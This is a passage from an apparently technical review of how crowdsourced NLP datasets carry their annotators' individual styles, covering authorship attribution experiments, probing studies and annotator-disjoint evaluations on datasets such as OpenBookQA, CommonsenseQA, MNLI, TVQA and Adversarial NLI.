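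They take this as evidence that such algorithms serve people with popular opinions better. Carelessness could also contribute, because careless labellers also disagree with others and are hard to predict. To tell a careless labeller from one with a consistent minority view, researchers need to know whether a person's judgments follow a stable pattern.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for patterns in individual annotators' judgments and prose, using two datasets where four people labelled the same sentence pairs and explained each label in writing. In the first dataset, which uses the same three labels as MNLI, their agreement was only moderate, with Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.41 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). One person wrote the longest explanations. Another used words like "might" and first-person pronouns the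 most, and also chose "neutral" most often.

Chen and colleagues then trained classifiers to say which of the four had produced an annotation. Chance is 25%. A classifier based on length, pronouns and similar features was right 50.2% of the time. One based on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, did worse, at 41.9%, because the embedding included the sentence pair and mostly reflected its subject. To remove the subject, they took the embedding E₂ of the label and explanation and the embedding E₀ of the sentence pair, both scaled to length one, and subtracted the part of E₂ that points in the same direction as E₀:

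E₂ − (E₂ · E₀) E₀

This raised accuracy to 56.5%, which is still too low to identify the author of a single explanation reliably.

Groups of annotations were much easier to attribute to their annotator. Averaging several embeddings from the same person cancels out much of what is specific to individual sentence pairs, while the person's repeated habits remain. In this test, accuracy rose from 57.3% for single annotations to 96.4% for averages of 50. Classifiers trained on these averages did not work reliably on individual annotations. A person's habits can therefore be very consistent over many examples and barely visible in any one of them. The test included only four annotators, so its results are a poor guide to a pool of several hundred, where many more people would resemble one another.

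Chen and colleagues also had language models imitate each annotator. As one would expect, models given only an annotator's ID could not do this. For the inference dataset, they trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, on each person's annotations. A classifier given groups of outputs from the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with these adapters assigned the intended annotator an average probability of 0.85. When the model instead had no training on the person's annotations, but had 50 of them and a written profile in its prompt, the average probability was 0.49.

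They further trained the models to prefer the target person's explanation to another annotator's explanation for the same label, which raised the figure from 0.85 to 0.87. The imitation remained hard to recognise in single outputs. A language model asked to match each output to one of the four people's annotations of the same sentence pair picked the right person 33% of the time.

In one of their side experiments, a single model for all four people, given an ID for the person to imitate, distinguished them much less well than the four adapters did, even though it had everyone's data to learn from. An ID in the input may be a weak way to connect a person with their habits. If the same is true of BERT, the gains that Geva and colleagues measured in 2019 understate what the writer's identity could contribute, and the small gain on CommonsenseQA is even less reason to dismiss it. The tasks and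 models are very different, though, so this is only a possibility.

### Translators and speakers

In machine translation, researchers sometimes want the model to learn a person's style. Two English translations of the same sentence from *Pinocchio* show how styles can differ. In one, the puppet's "mouth opened as wide as an oven" when he yawned, and in the other "he opened a mouth that seemed as wide as an oven". Both are correct, so a model cannot choose between them unless it has learned which translator to follow.

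Wang, Hoang and Federico (2021), in *Towards Modeling the Style of Translators in Neural Machine Translation*, point out that the large collections used to train translation systems, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament and TED talks, mix the work of professional translators, each with their own consistent style. Developers usually train on the whole mixture without telling the model who translated each example. The situation is the same with a crowdsourced dataset, except that translations have no labels that a translator's style could reveal.

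*Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025), the source of the *Pinocchio* example, describes how to convey a translator's style without an ID. A language model compares the translator's version with a standard translation and lists the translator's characteristic choices as guidelines, which another translator or model can follow. Unlike an ID, these guidelines are informative even to a model that has never seen the translator's work.

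*Extreme Adaptation for Personalized Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a translation model with parameters specific to each speaker whose words it translates. The researchers measured the results with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. The score rose by 0.99 points for English to French, 0.74 for English to German and 0.40 for English to Spanish, which are small but statistically significant gains.

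The researchers also trained a classifier on the human translations to identify the speaker of each sentence. It was more accurate on the personalised model's output than on the ordinary model's, but most accurate on the human translations. So the personalised model had reproduced some of each speaker's style.

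## Recognising the writer from the text alone

Without an ID, a writer's personal habits can help a model only if the text reveals who wrote it. In their second experiment, Geva and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing the correct answer to every example in the same three datasets with a label for its writer. They used the IDs of the five most productive annotators in each dataset as labels and labelled everyone else OTHER. They then fine-tuned BERT-base, with the same settings as before, to choose among these six labels.

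For each of the five writers they calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of the examples the model attributes to a writer that this person really wrote. Recall is the proportion of the writer's examples that the model attributes to them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Geva and colleagues measured how well a model recognises the writer of an example from its text. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. On CommonsenseQA, the model's scores for the five writers were between 0.76 and 0.91. Its score was 0.8 for the OpenBookQA writer who produced 24% of the questions, and below 0.5 for all five MNLI writers. Geva and colleagues conclude that the model is better at recognising people who wrote more examples.

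### Why productive writers score higher

Part of that pattern comes from F1 itself. Suppose a recogniser finds 80% of any writer's examples and also wrongly attributes to that writer 5% of everyone else's. The table shows the result for 1,000 examples, using the shares of the top writer in OpenBookQA, the top writer in MNLI and the fifth most productive writer in MNLI.

| Writer's share | Examples written | Found | Wrongly added | Precision | F1 |
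|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 240 | 192 | 38 | 83% | 0.82 |
| 9.6% | 96 | 77 | 45 | 63% | 0.70 |
| 2.4% | 24 | 19 | 49 | 28% | 0.42 |

The recogniser is equally good at telling each of these people from the rest, but its wrong attributions to a rare writer outnumber its correct ones. Even a model that always names the first writer gets an F1 of 0.39 for that writer, while one that always names the third gets 0.05.

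Productive writers also supply more training examples, which should make their habits easier to learn. But neither effect explains the gap between datasets. The fifth most productive CommonsenseQA writer produced 10.8% of the questions, about 1,200, and scored at least 0.76. The top MNLI writer produced a similar share of a far larger dataset and scored below 0.5. One possible reason is that MNLI writers compose only one sentence of each pair, so the model has little of their prose to learn from. Another is that the subject of a CommonsenseQA question can reveal who wrote it.

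### Separating style from topic

CommonsenseQA questions came in sets of three about one concept, and a random split can divide a set between the training and development data. If Geva and colleagues kept Talmor and colleagues' main split, which puts 80% of the questions in the training set, about 96% of development questions (1 − 0.2²) had at least one other question from their set in the training data, ignoring sets that lost a question in screening. A model could then learn who wrote the questions about rivers, waterfalls and bridges without learning anything about how that person writes.

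Models cannot identify MNLI writers by their premises, because no premise occurs in more than one set, and these writers were the hardest to recognise. OpenBookQA writers received their science facts at random, so the assigned subject was probably a weaker clue to the writer than in CommonsenseQA. The 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA writer is therefore better evidence of a recognisable writing style than the higher scores on CommonsenseQA, although writers chose the second, everyday fact themselves and some may have kept returning to favourite subjects.

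Researchers in authorship attribution, which means identifying who wrote a text, have long faced this problem because most authors write about their own subjects. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) divides existing methods into those that rely mainly on content and those that try to reduce its influence. It puts BertAA, which fine-tunes BERT to identify the author, in the first group. Geva and colleagues' recogniser works in much the same way as BertAA.

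Researchers can reduce the influence of topic by counting only features that should not depend on it, such as punctuation and common words like "the" and "of", or by masking the words that carry the meaning. However, *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites findings that many supposedly neutral features correlate with topic, and calls the separation of style from content an open question.

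Researchers can also choose the comparison texts so that topic doesn't help identify the writer. In 2022, Wegmann and colleagues trained a model to match Reddit posts by the same person, and for some versions they drew the non-matching posts from the same conversation or forum, as *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains. A third option is to test on new topics, but these may still resemble the training topics. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) argues that this overlap can inflate scores and make the ranking of models unstable.

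Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much difference topic can make. They used English translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different words, and trained RoBERTa-large to say which of two translations a passage came from. They controlled how far the content gave away the answer with a quantity they call overlap:

α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

C is the content of the passage, S is the translation, and I(C;S) is the number of bits by which knowing the content reduces uncertainty about the translation. When α is 0, the two translations cover entirely different passages, so content is enough to tell them apart. When α is 1, they cover the same passages and differ only in style.

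A classifier trained at α = 0 was 94.9% accurate on test data of the same kind, but only 55.3% accurate on test data with α = 1, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored between 86% and 89% on every kind of test data. So the model could learn style, but largely failed to when content was an easier clue. A classifier trained to recognise CommonsenseQA writers would face conditions close to α = 0 if few writers worked on the same concept. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of text, and the styles are those of translations, not individual authors.

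The explanations that Chen and colleagues analysed are closer to the case of crowdworkers. Topic couldn't identify the writer there, because all four annotators explained the same sentence pairs, and all explanations of a given pair were kept together in either the training set or the test set. The classifiers' success therefore reflects the annotators' own habits. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the stylistic differences were real by shuffling the four names within each sentence pair 5,000 times. The actual annotators differed much more from one another than the shuffled groups did.

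### Recent results on short texts

Most examples in crowdsourced datasets are only a sentence or two long, so they show little of a writer's habits. *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026) used reviews with a median length of 50 to 60 characters and found that many contained too few clues to identify the author. Fine-tuning BERT also became unstable with more than 600 authors. The study proposes combining several posts by the same person when identifying the author.

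Passages of about 100 words can be enough to recognise who wrote them, even when topic is controlled for. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied models that a related team had trained to match passages from academic papers by the same group of authors. In each test, the model chose between a passage from another paper by the same group and a passage by different people. In the first 50 tests, the wrong passage came from the same field, and the best model was right in 49. In another 48, the right passage came from a different discipline and the wrong one from the original discipline, so matching by topic would give the wrong answer. The best model was still right in 46.

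These tests used only ten prolific groups of authors and two options at a time. On a large collection, the same model placed just 48.5% of the matching passages in its top 20 results.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) gave language models no list of candidates. It asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to identify who wrote texts published after the model's release. The model gave the right username for 16.8% of 1,258 Reddit comments, and for 10.4% after another model had rewritten the comments to hide the style but keep the meaning. The success rate stayed above half its original level, which suggests that content played a large part, although traces of style probably survived the rewriting.

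They also measured how well a model could identify a paper's authors from its topic alone, using 34 new papers on language processing. Given five keywords per paper and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, the model named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model was right 76% of the time. The full text adds more than style, since it also contains more detail about the subject and sometimes refers to the authors' earlier work.

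The Reddit result doesn't transfer easily to crowdworkers. Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of the texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar, and few crowdworkers have a public body of writing under their own name. But a model fine-tuned on a dataset with few writers can learn to recognise them from the training examples, as Geva and colleagues' recogniser did.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

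The recognition experiment shows that a model trained to name writers can identify them from the text. This is necessary for a task model to exploit personal style, but it doesn't establish that any task model does so. Geva and colleagues say the experiment shows that "annotator information is captured by the model", but they mean the model they trained to name writers. A model trained to answer the questions never receives the writers' names, and fine-tuning encourages it to detect the writer only as far as this helps it answer. The small gains from supplying the ID directly also leave open whether task models exploit personal style.

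A more direct method is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a finished model without changing the model. If the probe can predict a property from those states, the model's representation of the text contains information about it.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to recover the race, gender and age of Twitter users from their tweets. They trained neural networks to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user, and then probed the networks for the author's traits. Race was estimated automatically from location and wording, so it is closely tied to dialect. In the balanced data, each trait was equally common with both answers. In the unbalanced data, 80% of the tweets with one answer came from one group and 80% of those with the other answer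 came from the other group. Guessing a trait at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Task of the network | Trait | Classifier trained for the trait | Probe, balanced data | Probe, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Mentions | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Mentions | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mentions | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

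The networks contained information about the authors that their task didn't require, but less than a classifier trained to predict author traits could extract. By analogy, Geva and colleagues' F1 scores probably overstate how much a task model learns about its writers. The probes were more accurate when the trait predicted the answer, although the difference for age was tiny. Sentiment accuracy also rose from 67.4% to 79.5% with the unbalanced data, presumably because dialect now helped predict the answer.

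Elazar and Goldberg's results on balanced data don't show that the networks used the information they contained. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a part of MNLI in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help predict the labels. A probe then identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, almost the same as for a network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses (82.9%). Much of this information came from pretraining. When the researchers replaced the pretrained word vectors with random ones, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. These networks were older than BERT, but BERT is also extensively pretrained.

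The authorship models that Kulumba and colleagues examined also contained stylistic information that they did not all use equally well. Probes could read features such as word length and punctuation equally well from all of them and from a general-purpose model not trained to match authors. Yet a model that compared passages word by word found four times as many matching passages as one that first averaged each passage into a single vector. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) likewise found that probes could distinguish human from AI writing in German when the language models' own answers could not.

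### Probing a task model for its writers

No published study appears to have probed a model trained on crowdsourced examples for their writers' identities. Chen and colleagues used classifiers to identify individual annotators, but the classifiers took vectors from a general-purpose model not trained on the annotators' task. Elazar and Goldberg probed models trained on specific tasks, but for the broad groups that Twitter users belonged to, not for individual identities.

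Researchers could run the missing test on OpenBookQA by fine-tuning BERT on the questions and answers without any IDs, then training a probe to identify the main writers from its internal states. They should test the probe on questions based on facts absent from its own training data, so that it can't rely on topic. Comparing the result with BERT before fine-tuning would show whether learning the task made the writers easier to identify. Even if the probe scored poorly, another might still succeed. When Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to hide race from one classifier, that classifier's accuracy fell to chance, but a new one of the same design still reached 56%.

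To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answers change. Kulumba and colleagues did something similar with activation patching, which replaces a model's internal states for one text with those for another at a chosen layer. In the earlier example, researchers could take a question by A and replace only the part of the state that identifies the writer with the corresponding part from B's questions. If the model relies on knowing the writer, it should switch from favouring the longer option to favouring the shorter one. If its answers stay the same, it isn't using that information, even if a probe can easily read it.

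## Testing a model on writers absent from its training data

If a model relies on the habits of the people who wrote its training data, its score should fall on text written by other people. Geva and colleagues tested this in their third experiment. They re-split each of the three datasets so that no annotator's examples appeared in both the training and development sets (an annotator-disjoint split), then fine-tuned BERT-base with the same settings as before.

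In a single-annotator split, the development set contains every example written by one of the dataset's five most productive annotators, and the model trains on everyone else's examples. In a multi-annotator split, the development set contains every example written by five annotators who each wrote comparatively few. Each dataset has five splits of each type.

Holding out the most prolific OpenBookQA writer removes 24% of the data from training, and a model with less training data usually scores lower regardless of who wrote the test questions. Geva and colleagues therefore compared each split with a random split of the same size. They ran each comparison three times, or nine times for the multi-annotator splits of the two question-answering datasets, where the results varied a lot from run to run.

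The table shows accuracy on each annotator-disjoint split minus accuracy on the matching random split, in percentage points. A negative number means the model did worse on unfamiliar writers. The differences are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Dataset | Writers held out | Examples held out | Differences in the five splits | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
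| OpenBookQA | One top writer | 360 to 1,310 | −13.5, −5.8, −0.9, +3.1, +8.2 | 0.7 to 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | Five minor writers | 44 to 131 | −23.3, −19.4, −14.7, −13.7, −12.4 | 5.5 to 8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | One top writer | 1,200 to 1,900 | −3.8, −2.8, +1.6, +4.2, +7.7 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Five minor writers | 44 to 100 | −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8, +6.5 | 7.0 to 10.8 |
| MNLI | One top writer | 9,700 to 38,600 | −3.0, −2.5, +0.8, +2.9, +4.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
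| MNLI | Five minor writers | 6,000 to 7,200 | −4.6, −1.5, −1.1, +0.5, +2.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

The clearest result is for OpenBookQA's minor writers. Accuracy on their questions fell in all five splits, by 16.7 points on average. If accuracy on the random splits was about 52.2%, BERT-base's score on the original development set, the model answered only 29% to 40% of these writers' questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. In the other results, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

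### How much the small sets can show

Two of the CommonsenseQA sets contain 0.4% of 11,096 questions, or about 44, which is roughly nine per writer. A single question changes the accuracy on such a set by 2.3 points. If a model answers a proportion p of questions correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy near one half, measured on 44 examples, has a standard error of 7.5 points. The matching random split is equally small, so the difference between the two has a standard error of about 10.7 points. The standard deviations for these two sets are 10.5 and 10.8 points, almost exactly what chance alone would produce.

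Running the comparison nine times removes only part of this uncertainty. If each run used a new random split, averaging the runs largely cancels out the variation between splits. But the 44 questions by the held-out writers are the same in every run, so if they happen to be unusually easy or hard, every run is off by the same amount.

The largest CommonsenseQA difference, −9.5 points on about 100 questions, has a standard error of nearly 6 points when both sources of error are included. None of the five differences is large enough to rule out chance, so the multi-annotator splits can't show whether models do worse on questions from new CommonsenseQA writers.

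The OpenBookQA sets are not much bigger, so each figure is rough, and a drop of 23 points on 44 questions could easily have been 10 or 35. But all five sets, which together contain about 390 questions, show a drop. If no writer belongs to more than one set, the average drop is more than five times its standard error.

MNLI's test sets, by contrast, are large enough for a difference of two or three points to be meaningful, but their writers are not minor contributors. Five writers who together account for 1.5% of MNLI produced about 1,200 pairs each, more than the dataset's average of 1,059 per writer.

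### Easy writers and hard writers

Even a reliable difference is hard to interpret, because some people write easier questions than others. Let a be the model's accuracy on one writer's questions when it has trained on none of them. Let b be its accuracy on that writer's questions after it has trained on some of the others by the same person, and let r be its accuracy on the random split. The table reports a − r, which has two parts:

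a − r = (a − b) + (b − r)

The term a − b is the effect of leaving the writer out of the training data, which is what the experiment is meant to measure. The term b − r shows how easy the writer's questions are, compared with the average question, for a model trained on that writer. If a writer's questions are easy, a − r can be positive even when the model relies heavily on recognising writers. Geva and colleagues warn that the single-annotator results might mislead for this reason.

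In MNLI, b − r also depends on how carefully the writer worked. About 98% of the examples have only the writer's own label. If a writer often put sentences in the wrong box, the model is marked wrong for labeling those sentences correctly, and the writer looks difficult.

Which writers are in the training set can matter more than whether they also appear in the test set. Malaviya and colleagues got 87.4% accuracy when they trained on a random set of writers and tested on the rest, and 87.1% when they mixed everyone's questions. Accuracy was 84.3% when they trained on the writers who spent the least time per question.

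### The augmentation test

To separate the two terms, Geva and colleagues took the single-annotator splits and moved a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out writer's examples into the training set. They kept the training set the same size by removing an equal number of other writers' examples, then measured accuracy on the examples left in the development set.

They reasoned that adding a few of a writer's questions to the training data should raise a low score if the model had not learned that writer's language, but should change it little if the questions were inherently difficult.

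On both question-answering datasets, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points for all five top writers. For OpenBookQA, a tenth of a writer's output is only 36 to 131 questions, in a training set of more than 4,000. Accuracy on MNLI changed only marginally, although a tenth of a writer's output there is about 970 to 3,900 pairs. Geva and colleagues conclude that the OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA writers were not inherently difficult, whereas the MNLI differences mostly reflect difficulty. They suggest that a model trained on MNLI is less sensitive to any one writer because the dataset is large and the work is spread more evenly across writers.

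The test also helps explain the mixed results in the table. The model scored 0.9 points lower on the top OpenBookQA writer than on the random split. If training on a few of that writer's questions raises accuracy by 10 to 20 points, then a − b is between −10 and −20, and b − r is between about +9 and +19. So the writer's questions were easy for a model trained on some of them, and this hid the loss from not training on any. Accuracy on at least four of the five top OpenBookQA writers must have been above the random split in this way.

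Geva and colleagues ran the augmentation test only on the single-annotator splits, not on the minor writers whose questions caused the large drops. The test would have been hard to run on those writers, since five people wrote just 44 questions and a 10% sample would be only four. The random splits consist largely of questions by prolific writers, so the multi-annotator comparison is also a comparison of minor and prolific writers, and minor writers' questions may be harder.

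The minor writers' questions can't be much harder for people, because Mihaylov and colleagues' five-worker check removed questions that people often got wrong. They could still be harder for a model that depends on shortcuts. On the original development set, the two simple networks given only the answer options scored 54.4% and 56.9%, while BERT-base, which was also given the question, scored 52.2%. Much of BERT-base's score may therefore have come from regularities in the options. If the minor writers' wrong options lacked those regularities, the model would fail on their questions without having learned anything about particular people. It would still depend on artifacts, but on ones that the prolific writers shared.

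### Shared content as a rival explanation

The augmentation test has another weakness, even where Geva and colleagues ran it. One writer's questions can share subject matter as well as style. If a writer based several questions on one fact or concept, moving some of them into the training data might teach the model the content of the rest. Geva and colleagues chose the examples to move at random and don't mention keeping related questions together.

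Content shared between training and test data often inflates test scores. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* found that between 28% and 34% of the test questions in three popular datasets overlapped with training questions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured a similar effect in detectors of hallucinations, the false answers that language models give. Its data contain several questions about each of many scientists. Detectors scored higher when a random split put questions about the same person on both sides than when each person's questions stayed together. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector, one method's scores were 0.01 to 0.03 higher with the random split, and a small neural network's were 0.14 and 0.18 higher. Part of the increase may come from a difference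 in procedure, since the grouped scores used cross-validation and the random ones used a single test set.

Whether the same thing happened in the augmentation test depends on how the questions in each dataset relate to one another.

In CommonsenseQA, one person wrote each set of three questions about a concept. If a random 30% of a writer's questions move into training, about 51% of the remaining questions (1 − 0.7²) have at least one question from the same set in the training data. If 10% move, the figure is 19%.

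But a sibling question is a bad guide to the answer, because its correct option is wrong in the other two questions. Talmor and colleagues blamed this kind of memorisation for BERT's lower score on their random split. All ten models they trained scored lower on the random split than on the one that kept concepts apart, by an average of five points. Four models that had no training on the dataset each had scores within 1.5 points of each other on the two splits, so the test questions were about equally hard, and the gap came from what the other models had learned in training. A model could in principle rule out an answer it had already seen used for the same concept, but none of the ten seems to have learned this well enough to gain from it.

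Moving a writer's questions into the training data could raise accuracy through their content if the same concept and correct answer appeared together in both training and test questions. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, found that 15.78% of such pairs in the test questions also occur in the training data. That figure counts training questions by all writers. Moving at most about 570 of one person's questions would add far less overlap, unless that person often reused the same pairs. Shared concepts are therefore an unlikely explanation for a rise of 10 to 20 points on CommonsenseQA.

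Siblings probably also distort the main comparison. In a small random split, nearly every question has siblings in the training data, and they lower the score. In an annotator-disjoint split, the training data contains no siblings by the same writer, although other writers may have covered the same concepts. The random splits were therefore probably harder than they should have been, which would hide some of the loss on unfamiliar writers. This may be one reason CommonsenseQA shows no consistent drop.

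This effect does not hold for every dataset. *Commonsense Knowledge Salience Evaluation with a Benchmark Dataset in E-commerce* (2022) describes a dataset of judgments on statements, such as the claim that washing shoes requires laundry detergent. In that dataset, the split that kept concepts separate was harder than the random split.

In OpenBookQA, questions about the same science fact mostly come from different people. Mihaylov and colleagues gave out 1,326 facts at random, and each has about 4.5 questions on average. After Geva and colleagues held out the top writer, about 4,150 questions by other people remained, or 3.1 per fact. If the facts went out evenly at random, the chance that a given fact had no question among them is e^(−3.1), or about 4%. About 96% of the top writer's questions would then share a fact with a training question before any were moved into training, so adding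 them would teach the model few new science facts.

About 98% of the minor writers' questions shared a fact with a training question, as did about 98% of the questions in the matching random splits. Unfamiliar science facts therefore can't explain why accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points.

But the writers chose the everyday fact in each question themselves. In a separate experiment, Mihaylov and colleagues gave a model the right science fact for each question, and it scored 55.8%, about five points more than models without it. Adding the writer's everyday fact raised the score to 76.9%. If a writer often returned to the same household objects or animals, a few of that person's questions could teach a model content that helps it answer the rest.

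The augmentation test can't distinguish this kind of leak from a leak of style. Either leak makes a random split overstate how well the model would do on questions by new people, which is why Geva and colleagues recommend separating training and test annotators. But their stronger claim, that the model benefits from exposure to the *language* a writer generates, needs the subject matter to be the same.

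In MNLI, too, each writer composed three hypotheses per premise. The official split by Williams and colleagues keeps these together, but the augmentation test moved pairs into training individually. Once 30% had been moved, about half of the remaining pairs shared a premise with a pair in training. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that seeing a premise in training helped BERT-base little. It also suggests that knowing a writer's style helped little, at least for these five writers and with a training set of several hundred thousand pairs.

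### A test that could separate style from content

The augmentation test would be better with a control. Researchers could move some of one writer's questions into training and measure the gain on that writer's remaining questions. They could then repeat the test with the same number of questions by other people, matched by subject. If style matters, the writer's own questions should help more. For CommonsenseQA, they would also have to move all three sibling questions together, so that none stayed in the development set.

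OpenBookQA is the easiest dataset in which to count how often a writer returned to the same science fact. Its listing on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, includes the science fact behind each question and an anonymised code for the worker who wrote it. The everyday facts that writers also recorded would be harder to match, because Mihaylov and colleagues found that they were often incomplete or only distantly related to the question.

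## Later tests that keep training and test annotators apart

In the annotator-disjoint splits of Geva and colleagues, some development sets were tiny, and the difficulty of a writer's questions was hard to distinguish from the effect of leaving that writer out. Other researchers have since separated training and test annotators in different kinds of data, and some of their designs avoid one or both problems.

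### Video questions answered without the video

TVQA is a dataset of 152,545 questions that 1,413 annotators wrote about short clips from six television series. Each question has five options, so guessing gets 20%. In *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020), Yang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the questions and options, without the video or subtitles. The model chose the right option 48.9% of the time, and 46.6% when it saw only the options.

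Yang and colleagues got the annotator IDs for TVQA from the dataset's creators. For each of the top ten annotators, they set aside 1,980 questions for training and 220 for validation. They trained one model per annotator and tested each model on all ten validation sets. Most models were less accurate on other annotators' questions than on new questions by the annotator they were trained on.

The matrix also shows how much the annotators differ. Models trained and tested on a single annotator's questions scored 90.0% for w118, 64.5% for w14, 31.4% for w24 and 24.6% for w313. These differences make it hard to compare cells, because a model trained on w118's questions would score lower on w313's even if unfamiliarity with the annotator played no part.

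The second experiment is easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues split the questions written by the same ten annotators in eleven ways. In one split, all ten annotators appeared in both the training and validation sets, and the model scored 50.6%. In each of the other ten splits, the model was trained on nine annotators' questions and tested only on the tenth's. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the differences they report.

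| Annotator held out | Accuracy | Change from the overlapping split, in points |
|---|---|---|
| w118 | 73.8% | +23.2 |
| w14 | 48.9% | −1.7 |
| w17 | 45.0% | −5.6 |
| w19 | 44.6% | −6.0 |
| w297 | 40.0% | −10.6 |
| w366 | 39.3% | −11.3 |
| w2 | 38.4% | −12.2 |
| w254 | 33.3% | −17.3 |
| w24 | 30.5% | −20.1 |
| w313 | 30.0% | −20.6 |

Accuracy fell for nine of the ten annotators. Each annotator's change reflects both how unfamiliar their writing was to the model and how difficult their questions were. But every annotator is held out once, so easy and hard writers should roughly cancel out in the average, provided the overlapping validation set drew equally on all ten people. The average change is −8.2 points, much more than chance would produce with 220 questions per person. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the training sets the same size, but a tenth less data is unlikely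 to lower accuracy that much.

In the matrix, the model scored 48.9% on w14's questions after training on nine other people and 64.5% after training on w14's own 1,980 questions, which is probably only about a ninth as much data. The drop of 1.7 points therefore understates the large benefit of training on this writer. The drop for w118 also understates this benefit, since w118's questions were easy for every model but easiest for the one trained on them. Difficulty probably explains most of the two largest drops, for w24 and w313, because even models trained on these annotators' own questions did poorly on them.

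Yang and colleagues suspect that w118 did so well because this annotator's questions resemble other people's. The questions w118 wrote must also contain a very strong clue to the answer, since a model got nine out of ten right without the video. Other annotators probably left the same clue less consistently.

TVQA has about seven questions per clip, and the description doesn't indicate that Yang and colleagues kept a clip's questions together. If one person wrote several of them, the overlapping split could have leaked content about the clip as well as the writer's style, as in the augmentation test.

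Even so, this is the clearest support for the 2019 finding, because it repeats the drop on a fourth dataset with larger samples and a more balanced design. The effect was limited. The model beat guessing by 30.6 points on familiar annotators and by 22.4 on unfamiliar ones, so it kept about three quarters of its advantage. Part of the advantage it kept may come from ordinary knowledge of how stories go. A model trained on TVQA also scored 33.5% on MovieQA, a similar dataset about films, compared with 37.3% for a model trained on MovieQA itself.

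### Writers who appear only in the test set

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) planned for the problem while collecting the data for *Adversarial NLI*. Their dataset uses the same three labels as MNLI, but the writers had to fool a model. Each writer saw a premise of several sentences and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. If the model predicted the label correctly, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in the next two. Other workers then checked the hypotheses that fooled the model.

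Each round used a stronger target model. The first was BERT-large trained on SNLI and MNLI, and the later ones were groups of RoBERTa models also trained on data from earlier rounds. The dataset has 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples, and every test example fooled the target model in its round.

Nie and colleagues put the examples from some writers, whom they call exclusive, only in the test set. They compared the scores on these examples with the scores on the whole test set. The table gives accuracies in percent, and guessing would score 33%. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset converted to the same format, and XLNet is another pretrained model.

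| Model | Training data | Whole test set | Exclusive writers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 19.8 | 19.9 | +0.1 |
| BERT | the same and round 1 | 35.0 | 34.2 | −0.8 |
| BERT | the same and rounds 1–2 | 44.6 | 43.2 | −1.4 |
| BERT | the same and rounds 1–3 | 50.5 | 46.3 | −4.2 |
| BERT | the same, rounds 1–3 and FEVER | 49.3 | 44.2 | −5.1 |
| XLNet | the same, rounds 1–3 and FEVER | 55.1 | 52.0 | −3.1 |
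| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 31.1 | 31.4 | +0.3 |
| RoBERTa | the same and FEVER | 32.8 | 33.7 | +0.9 |
| RoBERTa | the same, FEVER and round 1 | 35.8 | 36.8 | +1.0 |
| RoBERTa | the same, FEVER and rounds 1–2 | 43.7 | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| RoBERTa | the same, FEVER and rounds 1–3 | 53.7 | 49.7 | −4.0 |

Nie and colleagues call the differences "negligible" and conclude that their models do not rely too much on writing style. That description fits the rows with little or no new training data, but not the rows with all three rounds, where the gap is 3 to 5 points. For BERT, that gap is about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing.

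The true gap is probably larger, because the whole test set includes the exclusive writers' examples, which lower its score. If these writers supplied half of it, BERT's gap of 4.2 points would mean a gap of 8.4 between the two groups of writers. The last RoBERTa row also seems to contain an error. Its scores on the three rounds are 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4, which average 55.0 when weighted by the number of test examples, not the reported 53.7. The same calculation reproduces the overall score in every other row, so RoBERTa's gap may be 5.3 points.

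Before training on any of the new data, the models did as well on the exclusive writers' examples as on the rest, so those examples were not harder in general. The gap appeared only after the models trained on the other writers' work.

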